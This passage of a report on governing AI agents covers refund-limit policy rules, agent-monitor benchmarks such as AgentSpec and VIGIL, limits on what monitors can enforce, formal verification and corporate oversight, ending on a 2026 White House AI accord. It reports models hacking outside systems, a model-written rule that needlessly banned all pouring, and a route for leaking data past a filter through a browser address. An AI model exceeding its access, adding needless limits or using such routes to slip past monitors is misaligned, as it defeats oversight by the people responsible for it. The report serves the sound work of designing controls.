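decision := "ask" if { input.amount > 0; total > 200; total <= 1000 }
```

Now the first $200 refund goes through, and the second takes the total to $400 and needs a supervisor's approval. A sixth would take the total to $1,200, which the engine refuses even if supervisors approved all the others. The platform has to take the figure for earlier refunds from the payment records, because a mistaken or manipulated agent could enter zero. Yu and colleagues follow the same principle in their system, which accepts facts from tool results and the user's messages but never from the model's claims.

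Even the improved rule leaves the merits of small claims to the agent.

### Accuracy, delay and wrong refusals

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. In the largest test, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent often refused on its own, but the paper's results by category add up to 422 cases in which it tried to run code. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 per cent. Excluding two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the relevant flaw, the figure is 91 per cent, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one in six interruptions was unnecessary.

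A simulated household robot carried out no hazardous tasks under AgentSpec, whereas without it the robot completed more than half of the tasks in several of the ten hazard categories. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell slightly under AgentSpec, from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. A self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Evaluating a rule took between one and three milliseconds, while a full agent run took roughly 10 to 25 seconds.

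These are good results, but people wrote the rules by hand and had descriptions of the benchmark's dangers. The results show that the language can express such rules, but they are weaker evidence of how well the rules would work against dangers that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they stopped 87.26 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its rules for the robot banned pouring altogether, which would also have stopped the robot from watering houseplants.

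AgentSpec did much worse in a later test by another group. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, collected 152 recorded runs of agents using add-on packages of instructions and tools. In 72 of them the agent had broken a written rule, and the other 80 were harmless. They compared AgentSpec with three alternatives: Progent, which permits only listed kinds of tool call; a language model acting as judge (Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded); and their own system, VIGIL.

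| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

Many of these violations consisted of several actions that each looked acceptable individually. In one run, an agent estimated how a car's camera was moving and passed the estimate to the next program, although a rule required validation first. AgentSpec and Progent check each action separately, and no single action in that run was forbidden. VIGIL keeps a history of the run and uses a mathematical solver to look for contradictions between that history and the rules. The comparison favours VIGIL somewhat, because its developers chose runs with the kind of violation it was built to find. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark where a single action often reveals the problem, AgentSpec caught 96.7 per cent of violations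 and VIGIL caught 99.3 per cent.

A longer memory takes more time to use. VIGIL averaged 4.38 seconds per run, but 4.05 of those seconds went to a language model translating the written rules into formal ones. A company could do that translation once and store the result. The check itself took 0.27 seconds.

Where a control sits also affects how many violations it catches. ActPlane, a system that enforces rules in the operating system, caught 77.2 per cent of violations in its developers' tests, while filters on prompts and tool calls caught 34 to 40 per cent (*ActPlane*, 2026).

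Language models can also apply a clear policy accurately, at least on simple cases. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), a model, a set of logical rules and a simpler program each judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but the test was small and the researchers had designed the scenarios together with the rules. The methods differed in how much computation they needed. Each full check by the model used more than 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. Yu and colleagues found that their rule check took about three microseconds per decision, whereas having a language model read the conversation before each change made the simulations take 74 per cent longer.

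The rules in that study came from written customer-service policies, which a language model had converted into code. They reduced the share of an airline agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, and a retail agent's from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Part of the airline agent's improvement came from making only a third as many changes. It still completed more of its tasks, because an improper cancellation counts as a failure.

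The conversion initially produced some unusable rules. For example, "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Yu and colleagues built automatic checks to repair or discard such rules. In an experiment without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

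Rules that work may still refuse legitimate requests. One of the airline rules stopped passengers with the cheapest tickets from upgrading their cabin, although the policy allowed it. In the banking simulation, a rule against paying unknown recipients also blocked payment of a bill whose account number appeared only on the bill itself. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an earlier replay in which general-purpose rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

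*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests a few simple checks placed in front of an airline agent's tools. Each check reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. With four checks in place, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many trials found almost the same gain. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, but GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in a smaller test. Overall figures like these can hide a bad check among good ones.

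The researchers also compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation rule fired 161 times and was right every time, while the baggage rule fired 42 times and was right twice. They chose to let a call go through if the check itself crashes, to avoid adding wrong refusals. For a refund limit, the retailer would probably block the call instead and accept that customers sometimes wait while an engineer repairs the check.

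## What technical enforcement can and cannot guarantee

Test results show how often a control worked in the cases tested, but a guarantee must also cover untested cases. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that most current safeguards for agents cannot provide such a guarantee, however good they become, but that a platform built differently can.

### McCann's argument

McCann starts from two boundaries. One encloses everything a system can do to the outside world, which depends on its tools, programming language and network connections. The other encloses everything the company's rules and checks cover. The two rarely match, because different teams usually set them at different times.

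A mismatch between rules and actions leaves some actions that no rule covers, which McCann calls ungoverned capabilities, and some rules that apply to nothing the agent can do, which McCann calls "theater". Suppose an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent can still leak confidential data from the database by putting it into a web address and opening that address in its browser, which the filter doesn't check. The filter also searches email subject lines for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any. McCann accepts that such a rule may satisfy a regulator or prepare for a future tool, but it prevents no harm today and can make coverage look better than it is.

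Adding filters does not reliably close the gap, because agents can combine their tools in too many ways for anyone to check them all. An agent with 10 tools and 100 settings for each has 1,000 possible actions at every step, and 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences over 20 steps.

McCann's next premise is that no software can read the code of an arbitrary program, such as an AI agent, and always work out correctly in advance whether it will ever break the rules. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that property.

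No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever refund more than $1,000. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P with its payments disabled and then refunds $5,000. The new program issues the refund only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

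McCann concludes that a platform should stop trying to judge programs and instead check the effects they request. In the proposed design, the agent's code can only compute. To make anything else happen, it has to produce a directive, a piece of structured data that specifies the desired effect, the requester and the details. One boundary receives every directive and either carries it out or refuses it. The boundary only has to check whether the directive has the required permission, which a short calculation can determine.

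McCann calls the resulting property coterminous governance. A system has it if:

1. every effect that the system can express passes through a governance boundary, and
2. the system's basic operations are sufficient for all the computations it is meant to perform.

The second condition rules out the easy solution of a system that is safe because it can do almost nothing.

A companion paper contains 454 theorems about a design of this kind. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified them. Two of the results are that every program expressible in the system is governed and that the permitted operations can still express any computation. McCann works at Mashin, Inc., and the proofs are in a public code repository under that company's name. McCann therefore has an interest in the design, but anyone can rerun the check.

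### How far the argument reaches

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can take any program as input, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but a company may not need all three properties. A checker that rejects whatever it cannot analyse can be safe, though it will reject some harmless programs. Restricting the language in which programs are written also helps. McCann notes that Rego, the language of the retailer's refund rule, has no loops, so evaluating a policy always finishes.

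A control on an action's path has an even easier task, because it does not have to predict anything. McCann writes that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy, but this applies before the program has chosen the action. Once an agent has asked to refund $2,500, the gateway only has to compare that amount with the refund limit. McCann's own boundary works the same way, and he reclassifies any monitor that can block actions as a governance boundary. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on advance analysis of agents, not against the gateways and policy engines that companies already use.

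A disagreement remains about how to build the boundary. McCann holds that companies must design the separation in from the start and cannot add it to existing software. But a sandbox whose only exit leads to the gateway comes close to the same result. McCann objects that people have to trust the software that implements such a sandbox, whereas the proposed design comes with proofs.

The proofs of the safety theorems, however, assume that the computing code cannot affect the outside world directly. The system at first relied on a programming convention to ensure this, and a later companion paper replaces the convention with technical enforcement.

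McCann also warns that nearly complete coverage can be misleading. Suppose a monitor covers 99 per cent of the routes to the outside world, and each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking a route it misses. The chance that at least one action in *n* escapes is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 63 per cent after 100 actions and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. This calculation is a good reason to look for unwatched routes, but it is a poor estimate of the risk because agents do not choose routes at random. An agent that only looks up orders may never reach the gap, while one that an attacker has manipulated may go straight to it.

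Even if every message had to pass through the boundary, a check on permissions alone would not control what a permitted message contains. In McCann's example of the leak, the agent has permission to browse, so under the proposed design this check would let the browser's request through with the confidential data in the web address. To stop it, someone would have to write a rule about what web addresses may contain, and the agent could then disguise the data as an ordinary search.

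McCann attributes this difficulty to the fact that nobody can formally specify what counts as private or harmful in ordinary language. Rice's theorem does not explain it, because the theorem concerns programs rather than single messages. The theorem does become relevant if a permitted tool accepts code, because the directive then contains a program.

Cruder rules can be enforced without interpreting meaning. For example, once an agent has read customer records, the company could let it open only pages on an approved list. That would stop the leak however the agent disguised the data, but it would also stop the agent from looking up delivery times on the website of an unlisted courier. Companies that want finer judgement often have another model review the agent's actions and written reasoning, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*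 (2026), several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening.

Coterminous governance also doesn't require the rules to be good. Taken literally, the definition would fit a boundary that approved every request. McCann acknowledges this, writing that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". The design addresses the first of the five conditions for structural accountability, that every relevant action is covered. It also helps with evidence, because the boundary records its decisions. McCann leaves accountability itself outside the paper's scope.

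### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that checks every action cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses the simplest kind of monitor, which examines a run one action at a time, without information about later actions, and can only halt the program. The paper shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

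A rule is a safety property if every run of the program that breaks it does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair the breach. "Never pay more than $1,000 at once" is an example, since the breach occurs when the payment goes out. A monitor can halt the program just before then. Rules that depend on the history of a run can also qualify, such as one that forbids an action because of what the program has already read (Basin et al., 2012).

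"Every complaint eventually gets a reply" is a different kind of rule, known as a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the reply may still come, so there is never a point when the agent has definitely broken the rule. The monitor can't enforce the rule by halting the agent, because that would prevent the reply.

Adding a seven-day deadline creates a definite point of failure, but the monitor still can't prevent the failure, because it can't stop time from passing. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a refinement of Schneider's model that accounts for this by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

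Some rules concern how an agent's behaviour compares across runs. A retailer may require that a customer's nationality make no difference to a refund. When the agent refuses a claim, a monitor watching that run cannot tell what the agent would have done for a customer of another nationality, so it cannot enforce the rule as the agent acts. The retailer can look for such differences by submitting test claims that are identical except for nationality.

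Other researchers then gave monitors more powers. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which concerns the computers that run industrial machinery, describes a hierarchy of monitors studied by Ligatti and colleagues. The weakest can only halt a program. Some can suppress an action and let the program continue, and others can insert an action the program did not request. The strongest, called edit automata, can do both.

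The retailer's gateway can already refuse one refund without halting the agent's other work. If it could also insert actions, it might reply to the customer itself on the sixth day. A monitor that can edit the agent's actions could hold back the message "your refund is on its way" until the bank confirms the payment.

Edit automata can enforce some liveness properties, including certain rules about replies. But the versions engineers can build have a finite number of internal states, so they can enforce only a narrower class of rules. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected problems in the earlier theory and extended it to tools that rewrite a program before it runs.

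With more power, the monitor also takes actions of its own. If it sends a customer the wrong reply, the company has to explain what the monitor did as well as what the agent did.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| No single refund exceeds $1,000 | Yes, from the request alone |
| No customer receives more than $1,000 in 30 days | Yes, if it remembers earlier refunds |
| Every complaint eventually gets a reply | Only if it can send a reply itself |
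| Nationality makes no difference to the decision | No, because one run cannot show this |
| Only customers with faulty goods receive refunds | Only if a reliable record shows which goods were faulty |

### Four refunds of $190

The second rule in the table depends on memory. The retailer's improved policy supplies it by applying its limits to a 30-day running total for each customer. This policy is still a safety property, because the total exceeds the limit at a definite point, where the monitor can intervene. If a customer asks for four refunds of $190 in the same month, that point is the second refund, which takes the total past $200. The original policy would allow all four refunds because it compares each request separately with the $200 limit.

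The table compares the answers from the two policies, assuming that a supervisor approves each request that the improved one refers.

| Refund of $190 | Each refund checked separately | Total including this refund | Running total checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Allow | $190 | Allow |
| Second | Allow | $380 | Ask a person |
| Third | Allow | $570 | Ask a person |
| Fourth | Allow | $760 | Ask a person |

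A customer can still get around the running total. Someone with four accounts can collect $190 through each, because the platform keeps a total for each account rather than each person. A customer can also claim $190 every 31 days and receive $2,280 in a year, since each refund drops out of the 30-day total before the next claim. The agent might also give away store credit or replacement goods, which cost the retailer money but do not appear in the refund record.

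The total paid to one customer also doesn't indicate the total paid to all customers. If an attacker finds a complaint that always persuades the agent, 500 customers could each use it once. The retailer would lose $95,000 even though every payment complied with the rule.

The retailer can tighten the rule against each of these by linking accounts that share a payment card, lengthening the period, counting store credit, and capping what the agent pays out in a day. All of these are safety properties, so a monitor can enforce them. But someone has to think of them first, and each will block some honest customers. Two people in one household may share a card, and a product recall could exhaust the daily cap by mid-morning.

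Even checking a complete set of totals would not stop a first refund of $190 for headphones that were never broken, because the platform cannot inspect them in the customer's home. It can require a photograph or a courier's report, but then its decision is only as reliable as that evidence.

### What proofs about software now cost

Everything so far assumes that the monitor's software works. Formal verification can provide strong grounds for believing this. Engineers write a specification, which states precisely what a program should do, and then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

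Until recently, formal verification took too much work for nearly everyone. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs use). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It produced 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and the proof assistant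 Rocq checked them.

The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Even millions of inputs leave most possibilities untried. Claude instead proved that the test programs would finish normally for any input below 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of their built-in checks. It patched the bugs it found along the way. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets Claude could not prove.

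These proofs establish much less than the one for seL4, so the effort required is not directly comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The new proofs are mainly about crashes, so a library that returned a wrong answer without crashing could still pass. Even so, completing proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks greatly expands how much code a company can realistically check this way.

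AI suits the work of writing proofs because mistakes do little harm. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Kleppmann also expects AI to increase the need for verification, because people would otherwise have to review all the code that AI writes.

The methods are also reaching more common processors. Anthropic's proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model and far more widely used. Both projects verified the compiled program that the processor runs, so the proofs hold even if there is a fault in the compiler, the software that translates source code into that form.

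The retailer might use such methods to prove that, whatever order requests arrive in, the gateway never sends a payment to the bank unless the policy engine has allowed it or a supervisor has approved it. Cedar's developers have already proved properties of their policy language, and McCann's theorems concern the boundary itself. Proofs that take less work to produce may also relax the old requirement that a reference monitor be small enough for people to test completely, since a machine can check a proof about larger software.

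### What a proof leaves unproved

A proof shows that a model of the software meets its specification. It cannot show that the specification is what people wanted, and in many projects it does not show that the model matches the real program either.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a faulty specification. An AI system had to translate the false statement "if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51" into formal language. The correct figure is 45. The system declared *x* to be a whole number, although the original statement did not. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

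A company could make the same kind of mistake with refunds. It might prove that no customer receives more than $1,000 in 30 days, using a model that assumes each person has only one account. The proof would be valid, but a customer with four accounts could still receive more than $1,000.

Specialists also make mistakes in specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified programs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings.

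Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment in which a formal model did not match the program it was meant to represent. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and it essentially reproduced the published description of the general method Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across the leading AI systems in that study, formal models scored close to 100 per cent for correct syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the real software. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in showing that experts are needed, but the examples don't depend on that interest.

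Verifying the compiled program removes much of this second problem, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that people must still trust the formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, as well as the proof checker. Anthropic's proofs, for instance, assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory. A gateway that handles many requests at once would need a proof under different assumptions, and simultaneous requests can cause errors in a running total.

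Keles therefore wants people to stop describing software as "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved and what they have taken on trust. The Ethereum Foundation did something similar as an outside reviewer when it examined a company's announcement about SP1, a system for proving that a computation was done correctly. It went through the published code and listed what the proofs assume, including that the system's memory is consistent and that certain lookup tables are correct.

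Such a list for the retailer's gateway would include the accuracy of the payment records, the secrecy of the payment key and the identity of the supervisor who clicks "approve".

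## What technical controls need from the organisation around them

The retailer could prove that its gateway works as specified and still pay refunds it should have refused. People choose the limits the gateway enforces, grant exceptions to them, install the changes and decide what to do when an alarm goes off. Any of these tasks can go wrong without a fault in the software.

### The life of a refund limit

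A limit usually begins with someone's concern. Suppose a retailer's finance team, after an expensive month, proposes that the refund agent should pay no more than $200 without approval. This rule is easy to write because every request contains an amount. The fraud team may be more worried about who receives the money, but if nobody asks them, the retailer will carefully enforce a limit on amounts and leave the larger problem unaddressed.

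Someone then has to set the limit, which also determines how much attention staff can give each claim they review. If 80 claims a day exceed a $200 limit and one supervisor has seven hours a day to review them, each gets a little over five minutes. If the retailer lowers the limit to $100 and 300 claims exceed it, the same supervisor has 84 seconds for each. Unless the retailer also hires more reviewers, the stricter limit could let through more bad claims than the old one.

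In November the sales manager asks for a $500 limit for regular customers through the holidays. The request is reasonable and finance agrees, but in January nobody remembers to change the figure back, and the gateway goes on enforcing $500. An expiry date on the exception would have prevented this, but it would not help if managers kept renewing exceptions because the normal limit was inconvenient.

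*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) examines a trading portfolio that lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The bank's systems reported more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits in the first four months of that year, but managers mostly disregarded the breaches or raised the limits. A new risk model, adopted that January, roughly halved one measure of the portfolio's risk while the traders kept adding to their positions.

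Once people have agreed on a rule, an engineer has to install it. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after a mistake at this step. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm (2013), a technician copied new code to seven of eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. Incoming orders then activated an old function that was still on the eighth server, and the function sent a large number of unwanted trades to the market.

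Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the fault. But the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. To be useful, an alert needs a particular person who has time to read it, a deadline for responding, and a second person to receive it if the first is unavailable.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Its engineers looked for the cause while trading continued, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers activate the old function as well. The retailer's engineer on duty at night should know in advance that they may stop the refund agent before they understand the problem, and that nobody will punish them for a false alarm. Otherwise they may not use the stop mechanism in time, even if it works.

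After an incident, someone has to revise the rule. If 40 fraudsters have used the same story about a broken kettle, blocking that story is the quickest fix, but it would also turn away customers with broken kettles, and the fraudsters could switch to another appliance. Reviewers should instead ask why the day's unusual total didn't alarm anyone, and test the new rule on past claims before introducing it. The person who chose the original limit should contribute to the review but not lead it, because they have an obvious reason to blame the supervisor.

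### Who may change, check and stop a control

Several of these failures need only one careless or self-interested person, and a long-established defence is separation of duties. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark and David Wilson (1987) argued that businesses depend on it to prevent fraud and error. If different employees order goods, confirm their arrival and authorise payment, a thief needs an accomplice. At the retailer, the engineer who edits the refund rule should not also be able to approve the edit.

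Agents create a loophole in this arrangement, because an engineer could have one agent draft the change and another review it, each with its own account. The log would contain two names, but both agents would be following the same person's instructions. The duties are separate only if a different person is accountable for each.

The retailer also needs a control owner who can stop a release. AI developers have given that role different amounts of power. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties range from designing the company's safety policy to enforcing it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A Google DeepMind council periodically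 reviews how the company carries out its framework.

An adviser can be overruled even when right. The officer at Anthropic has a stronger position. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the officer and the chief executive together decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and must approve them again at least once a year. The officer's power depends largely on what happens when the two disagree. The officer can stop a release if either person's refusal is enough to hold back a model, but is only an adviser if the chief executive has the final say.

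Large companies often arrange these roles according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published in its current form in 2020. The division of roles in banks described earlier follows this model. At the retailer, the support team and the platform's engineers would form the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. The auditors would report to the board so that the managers they criticise cannot suppress their findings.

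Risk and compliance staff cannot do the auditors' job, even if they know more about refunds, because they helped choose the $200 limit and would be judging their own advice. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, argues that the three lines of defense model could help AI companies find risks that no team covers and give boards a better view of management. The model does not guarantee that problems are caught. JPMorgan had risk managers and internal auditors in 2012 and still suffered large trading losses. Each group may assume that another has checked, and an auditor may confirm that a manager signed every exception without asking whether the exceptions made sense.

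AI companies were slow to involve their boards in this work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a published frontier safety policy in 2023. An early comparison in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three policies. In all three, the companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, requiring signatories to designate at least one member of their management body to support and monitor how they manage the gravest risks.

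A board can act only on the problems it hears about, and the people who notice a failing control usually work several levels below it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff spoke up and the right executives heard them. Such a company lacks a way for staff to bypass executives and go to a board committee or a regulator, and protection from dismissal for anyone who does.

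### Managing agents as if they were staff

Companies have long experience of supervising workers who make mistakes, and some of it applies to agents. A manager assigns the task, limits what the worker may spend, and answers for the result. In some ways a company has more power over its agents than over its employees. An organisation that governs every agent in a system, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance, can change any of them without negotiating with anyone.

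But managers also rely on assumptions about people that fail for agents. Someone who handles ten difficult refund claims well in their first week can probably handle the easy ones. Reid and colleagues describe agents' capabilities as "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others, so an agent's success on hard claims is poor evidence that it can handle easy ones. They also distinguish capability from reliability, which is success on repeated trials of the same task. An agent that judges a claim correctly on Monday may misjudge it on Tuesday because the customer worded it differently. A trial period for an agent should therefore repeat the same claims many times with different wording.

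Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure is a weak control, though the same instruction is sensible for a new employee, because language models frequently misstate how confident they are. They also fabricate answers and lose track of long tasks. Early mistakes in a long plan compound with every later step, so a supervisor who reads only the finished work may find an error made hours earlier that everything since depends on.

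Reid and colleagues leave aside failures in which people ignore the governance they agreed to. The discussion so far has mainly been about those failures, and having an agent do the work does not make them rarer.

### Whether people can do the checking

All these structures assume that a person who looks at an agent's work will notice when something is wrong. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made entirely by software, some require that an official be able to override the software, and others require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

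Green cites evidence suggesting that people cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies also do harm, Green argues, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame from the agency that bought it to the clerk who used it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system.

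Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other evidence, supports the first part. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans using suggestions from what was presented as an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

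| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers were best at resisting bad suggestions, but even they were wrong more often than right after receiving one. Real systems make far fewer errors than the 30 per cent in this test, so readers would have less reason to distrust them, but would also encounter fewer errors that could cause harm.

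Approving an agent's request is a different task from reading a scan, and fewer people have studied it. Besides the 93 per cent approval rate mentioned earlier, Anthropic has published a comparison of new and experienced users of its coding agent, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

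Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, and watching may be the better method for code that a programmer can undo. It suits refunds less well, because the money has gone by the time anyone interrupts. The study also compares different groups of people, so those who kept using the agent may have trusted it more from the start.

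Approval rates are a poor measure of oversight. If two requests in every hundred deserve a refusal, a perfect supervisor approves 98 per cent and a supervisor who reads nothing approves 100. The retailer could tell them apart by adding made-up claims that should be refused to the queue and counting how many the supervisor refuses. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The retailer could then repeat the test at 84 seconds a claim and at five minutes, and use the results to choose its limit.

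Green's critique is strongest against a law or policy that calls for human involvement without specifying how it should work. It is weaker against an approval step where the reviewer sees a small number of unusual cases, gets information the agent did not choose, and is regularly tested on catching mistakes. Few companies have published such tests.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

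On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed an agreement that combines several of these structures. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the agreement is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The agreement has four layers.

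| Layer | What the company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Which models this covers, and how well a control must work |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Whether the team is separate from the people who run the controls |
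| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from all the others and ensure that someone fixes any faults | Whether the committee can stop a release |

("Alignment" here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.) The design has merits. It allows for the possibility that controls fail and assigns people to find out whether they do. The committee hears from the auditors as well as the teams that run the controls, so a manager cannot easily keep bad news from it. The internal team also has a broad task, which is to check "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection", in the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally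 Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The accord gives one internal team two jobs that the three lines model separates, the continuing work of risk and compliance staff and the independent testing of internal auditors, so it has one layer fewer than it seems to. A company could satisfy the text with a team that reports to the head of product. The accord also does not mention a control owner, the approval of exceptions or protection for staff who raise concerns. The board committee's independence will vary between companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

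The accord has no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that companies "should" establish the four layers and that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although some reports described the layers as mandatory. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens if a company does not comply. A company that falsely told customers it had kept its promises might face action for deceiving them, but the accord gives nobody the right to ask for proof.

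It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The date for the board committee is only a target. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

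A company can hire an auditor without providing the access and time an audit requires. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control meets a standard that is too low.

Some of this may change. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began 120 days of work, and commissioned a report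 from the president's science advisers that will cover model control and accountability (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The 120 days end in mid-February, after the companies' own standards are due.

### What the law requires inside companies

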